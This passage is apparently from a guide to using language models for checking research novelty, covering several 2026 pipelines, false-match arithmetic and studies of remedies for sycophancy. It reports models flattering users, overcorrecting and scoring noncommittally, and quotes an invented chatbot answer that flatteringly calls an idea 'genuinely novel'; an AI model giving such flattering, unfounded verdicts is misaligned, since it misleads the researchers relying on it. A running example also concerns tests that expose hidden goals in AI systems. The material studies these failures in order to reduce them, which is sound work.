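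The best support for asking for a refutation comes from a pipeline that Afzal, Nakov and colleagues presented in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (EACL 2026). They read reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and noticed that reviewers check authors' claims against earlier work instead of accepting them. They built the same check into their pipeline, which assesses finished papers.

1. The pipeline extracts the paper's text, its references and the sentences in which it cites them.
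2. GPT-4.1 writes five keyword queries for Semantic Scholar. The pipeline pools the results with the cited papers, ranks them and keeps 20.
3. GPT-4.1 lists each paper's methods, problems, datasets, results, evaluation and claims of novelty, then maps how the papers relate.
4. It compares each contribution that the authors claim with the most similar earlier work. The prompt tells it to "independently verify relationships" and to separate the differences that authors claim from those it observes.
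5. It summarises the comparison in a paragraph that cites the earlier papers.

Afzal and colleagues compared the summaries with reviewers' comments on 182 papers. They also compared reviewers of the same paper with one another.

| Compared with a human reviewer | Same reasoning | Same conclusion | More positive | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
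| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer, a model trained to write reviews | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |

Most of the gain came from the instructions. GPT-4.1 reached the reviewers' conclusion 24.7% of the time with a plain prompt and 71.5% with the new one. The new prompt changed many things at once, so the gain can't all be attributed to the search for a refutation. Also, about two thirds of the reviews were negative about novelty, so a prompt that made the model more critical would increase agreement even if the model judged novelty no better.

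The agreement figures are probably too high, because GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, rewrote the reviewers' scattered comments into the reference texts, and graded how well the two matched. Afzal and colleagues had also designed the prompts from the same 182 papers. The results were more modest when three doctoral students compared the pipeline's assessments with those of human reviewers. They preferred the pipeline's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% ties.

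When the pipeline did differ from the reviewers, it was usually more generous, even though it had no user to please. It also bases its main judgment on papers the submission cites and only flags the others for further comparison. This wouldn't work well for the researcher with the hidden-goals test, who can't cite the LessWrong post without knowing it exists.

### False matches

The question "Who has done this?" implies that somebody has, so a model may answer with a loosely related paper or, as in the knowledge check, invent a reference.

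Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new-looking proposals and put each original into a pool of up to 20 papers, so a good check should reject every proposal. They also collected 400 machine-generated ideas. For each idea, a labelling model found none of the contributions in the earlier literature but at least one in papers published after March 2026, so rejecting the idea is a false alarm. Among the seven existing checks they tested, those that rejected more of the disguised papers also tended to reject more of the ideas that researchers later carried out.

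Their own system, ClaimNov, rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers (97%) and named the right source for 366 of them. It rejected 1.5% of the later-realised ideas, whereas the same judge model without the claim-by-claim comparison rejected 11.8%. If 20 ideas in 100 are old, a check that catches 97% of old ideas correctly rejects about 19. With a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, it also rejects about nine of the 80 new ideas, so a third of its rejections are wrong, whereas with a rate of 1.5% it rejects about one new idea.

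These results show how well ClaimNov compares ideas with earlier papers, but they show little about how well it searches for those papers, because the source of each disguised paper was always in the pool. The labelling model also looked at only the eight closest earlier papers for each idea, so some of the 400 ideas may not have been new.

ClaimNov first splits a proposal into one to four claims, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result. For each claim it finds the closest claims of the same kind in earlier papers, and a model rates how fully each one covers the new claim. It converts the ratings to numbers *e* from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest and combines them:

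coverage = (*e*₁ + ½*e*₂ + ¼*e*₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

If one of ten papers covers the claim completely and the other nine don't cover it at all, coverage is 1/1.998, or about 0.50. The claim would count as half new under the formula, although one paper has already published all of it. ClaimNov doesn't rely on this number alone; a stronger model also reads the individual matches before giving the verdict.

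*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a set of tools for developing research ideas, includes a "scoop-check" that searches the live literature. It compares the idea with each of the closest works on problem framing, core mechanism, key insight and application domain, and takes the least novel result as the verdict instead of averaging. A single close precursor is therefore enough for an idea to fail the check, however many unrelated papers the search returned.

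The same rule makes a false match more likely as the number of comparisons grows. If each of ten comparisons independently has a 3% chance of wrongly reporting a complete overlap, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A researcher who uses this rule should read the earlier work that was reported as a complete overlap before giving up the idea. Asking the model for the overlapping passage makes this quicker.

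The scale that Liu, Yang and colleagues used in their study of searching for matching ideas suits step 4. Their prompt scores the new idea against each existing one separately, as Liu, Yang and colleagues describe, with these anchors:

| Score | Relation to the existing idea |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Identical or reworded |
| 0.3 | A strict subset of it |
| 0.5 | Shares about half of it |
| 0.7 | Minor similarities, with a different focus or core claim |
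| 1.0 | A distinct research direction |

The words are more useful than the numbers. A researcher who adds a permutation test (which shuffles the data to check whether a difference could be due to chance) to the method in the LessWrong post can tell from "shares about half of it" where to look for whatever is left.

### Why the comparisons count for more than the score

A model that compares an idea well with earlier work may still give it a noncommittal score. *Think-Probe-Respond*, published in August 2026, attributes this to a drift towards the middle of the scale. It gave six commercial models the ideas and related work from RINoBench. Like the models in the original RINoBench study, they mostly answered 3 or 4, although their written reasons were good. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a macro-F1 of only 17.1. In one case, reviewers gave a 1 to an idea for using neural networks to learn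 Green's functions, which help to solve differential equations, because the approach was already known. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the core components were well established but scored the idea 3.

The proposed remedy has three steps.

1. *Think.* The model receives the idea, the related papers and verbal descriptions of the five degrees of novelty, without the numbers. It reasons before it answers.
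2. *Probe.* When the reasoning ends, a program pauses the model and reads the numbers in its last layer. A simple classifier, trained on ideas with human scores, uses them to predict which description fits.
3. *Respond.* The program adds that description to the model's text, and the model writes a justification to go with it.

On nine open models, macro-F1 rose by an average of 22.30% over the best competing method. This is a relative gain, like going from 18 to 22 on a scale of 100. Final scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, while random guessing would score about 18.5. Six of the models now recognised at least one idea in the "not novel" category, but the three Qwen models still recognised none.

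Schopf and his co-authors conclude that models often know more about an idea's novelty than their scores show. Their data support this only moderately. When the classifier read the model's numbers at the first word of the reasoning, its macro-F1 averaged 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the end, so most of the information it used was present before the model had reasoned. The classifier may also have learned which kinds of idea ICLR reviewers tend to score highly.

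Nobody can apply this method to a commercial chatbot, because it needs access to the model's internal numbers. Telling the models to reason step by step instead helped some slightly and others not at all. If the score in step 5 disagrees with the comparisons from step 4, the comparisons are the better guide. Asking the question in several wordings is still useful, since changing one sentence moved GPT-5.4 from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and a verdict that holds across three wordings is at least stable.

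### Remedies for sycophancy

Hiding the owner, as in step 1, removes the cue that a sycophantic model responds to. Other remedies leave the cue in place and try to make the model respond to it less.

The simplest way to reduce flattery is to instruct the model against it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge between two parties, one of whom was the user. Telling them not to be sycophantic had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B but made GPT-4.1 overcorrect and favour the other party. When told instead to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, GPT-4.1 still favoured the user. A model that overcorrected when judging novelty could reject a good idea because its user had proposed it.

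More detailed instructions work better. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, used a system prompt that told models to hold their position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions while staying warm. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic.

| Model | No special prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
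| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

A stricter prompt with a neutral tone cut the rates by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then often failed to acknowledge what users had told them about themselves, in 8% to 42% of cases depending on the model. That is a drawback in a conversation about someone's troubles, but a researcher asking about earlier work can tolerate it.

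Rewording the request in the third person, as in step 1, may not work for every model. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), prompts that made the model reason reduced sycophancy most, and third-person rewording came last among the four remedies. In the "Honest Uncertainty" category, it raised sycophancy by 7 points. The ownership test shows whether rewording makes a difference for the model in use.

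Developers can also change the training. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, the most sycophantic model in their comparison, to follow Bayes' rule. They trained one version on 600 of the model's own answers, the ones closest to what Bayes' rule required, and trained another to prefer the closer of two candidate answers. The table shows how much the log odds shift when somebody states an opinion.

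| Version | Third party's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| Trained on its best answers | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

In the first trained version, the extra weight given to the user's opinion over other people's fell by 90%, but the model gave far more weight to anybody's opinion. A user's opinion would move this version from 50% to 68%, compared with 76% for the original. A researcher who says "I believe it's new" would see a somewhat smaller effect than with the original, and one who adds that a colleague agrees might see a larger one.

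The third kind of remedy, steering, changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers to be more sycophantic in three steps, and less so in three more. They used a tool that breaks the model's internal numbers into separate features, kept the features that grew steadily along those steps, and set them to zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

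On 50 scenarios, the steered model scored 0.33 for sycophancy, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. An earlier steering method scored 0.43. The better of two ordinary anti-sycophancy prompts also scored 0.33, so steering did no better than prompting. The steered model's score is the best of ten variants, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.48.

These studies tested their remedies on personal disputes, moral judgments, political questions and similar material, where a model has no earlier paper to find, and none tested them on novelty verdicts. Think-Probe-Respond did use novelty verdicts, but without a user.

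### Wording the result

Calling something "new" is a claim about everything that anyone has ever made public, but a search supports only the narrower claim that certain queries to certain sources on a certain date found nothing closer than a particular work. "No match found" is a better description of that result because a precursor may still exist after an empty search (the chance is about one in three in the earlier example with a hit rate of 0.8).

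Suppose that a chatbot gives the researcher this invented answer:

> This is a genuinely novel contribution. To my knowledge, nobody has used paired prompts to expose hidden goals in AI systems, and your statistical framework fills a critical gap in the literature.

"To my knowledge" sounds careful, but the reader can't tell what that knowledge covers or whether the chatbot searched at all. After the six steps, the answer might read:

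> A search on 7 October 2026 used eight queries in three vocabularies across Semantic Scholar, Google Scholar and LessWrong. The closest precursor is a LessWrong post from October 2024, which uses paired prompts to expose concealed goals but calls the method by another name. The post does not include a permutation test, and the search found no other work that adds one. It did not cover theses or work in languages other than English. No specialist has checked this result yet.

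The researcher learns from the second answer what to cite and what is left to claim. Reviewers still have to decide whether adding a standard statistical test to a published method is enough for a paper.

The researcher should check the details of each citation before passing the result on. Afzal and colleagues checked by hand 50 factual claims from their pipeline and found 34 accurate and two substantively wrong. The other 14 were partly right, typically a correct description with the wrong author or year. A reader who looks up the wrong author may conclude that the precursor doesn't exist.

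The form is also useful when the search misses earlier work. If the researcher had skipped the forums, the answer would have read "No match found in Semantic Scholar or Google Scholar on 7 October 2026; LessWrong not searched", and any reader who knows that people discuss AI alignment on LessWrong would have known to look there next.
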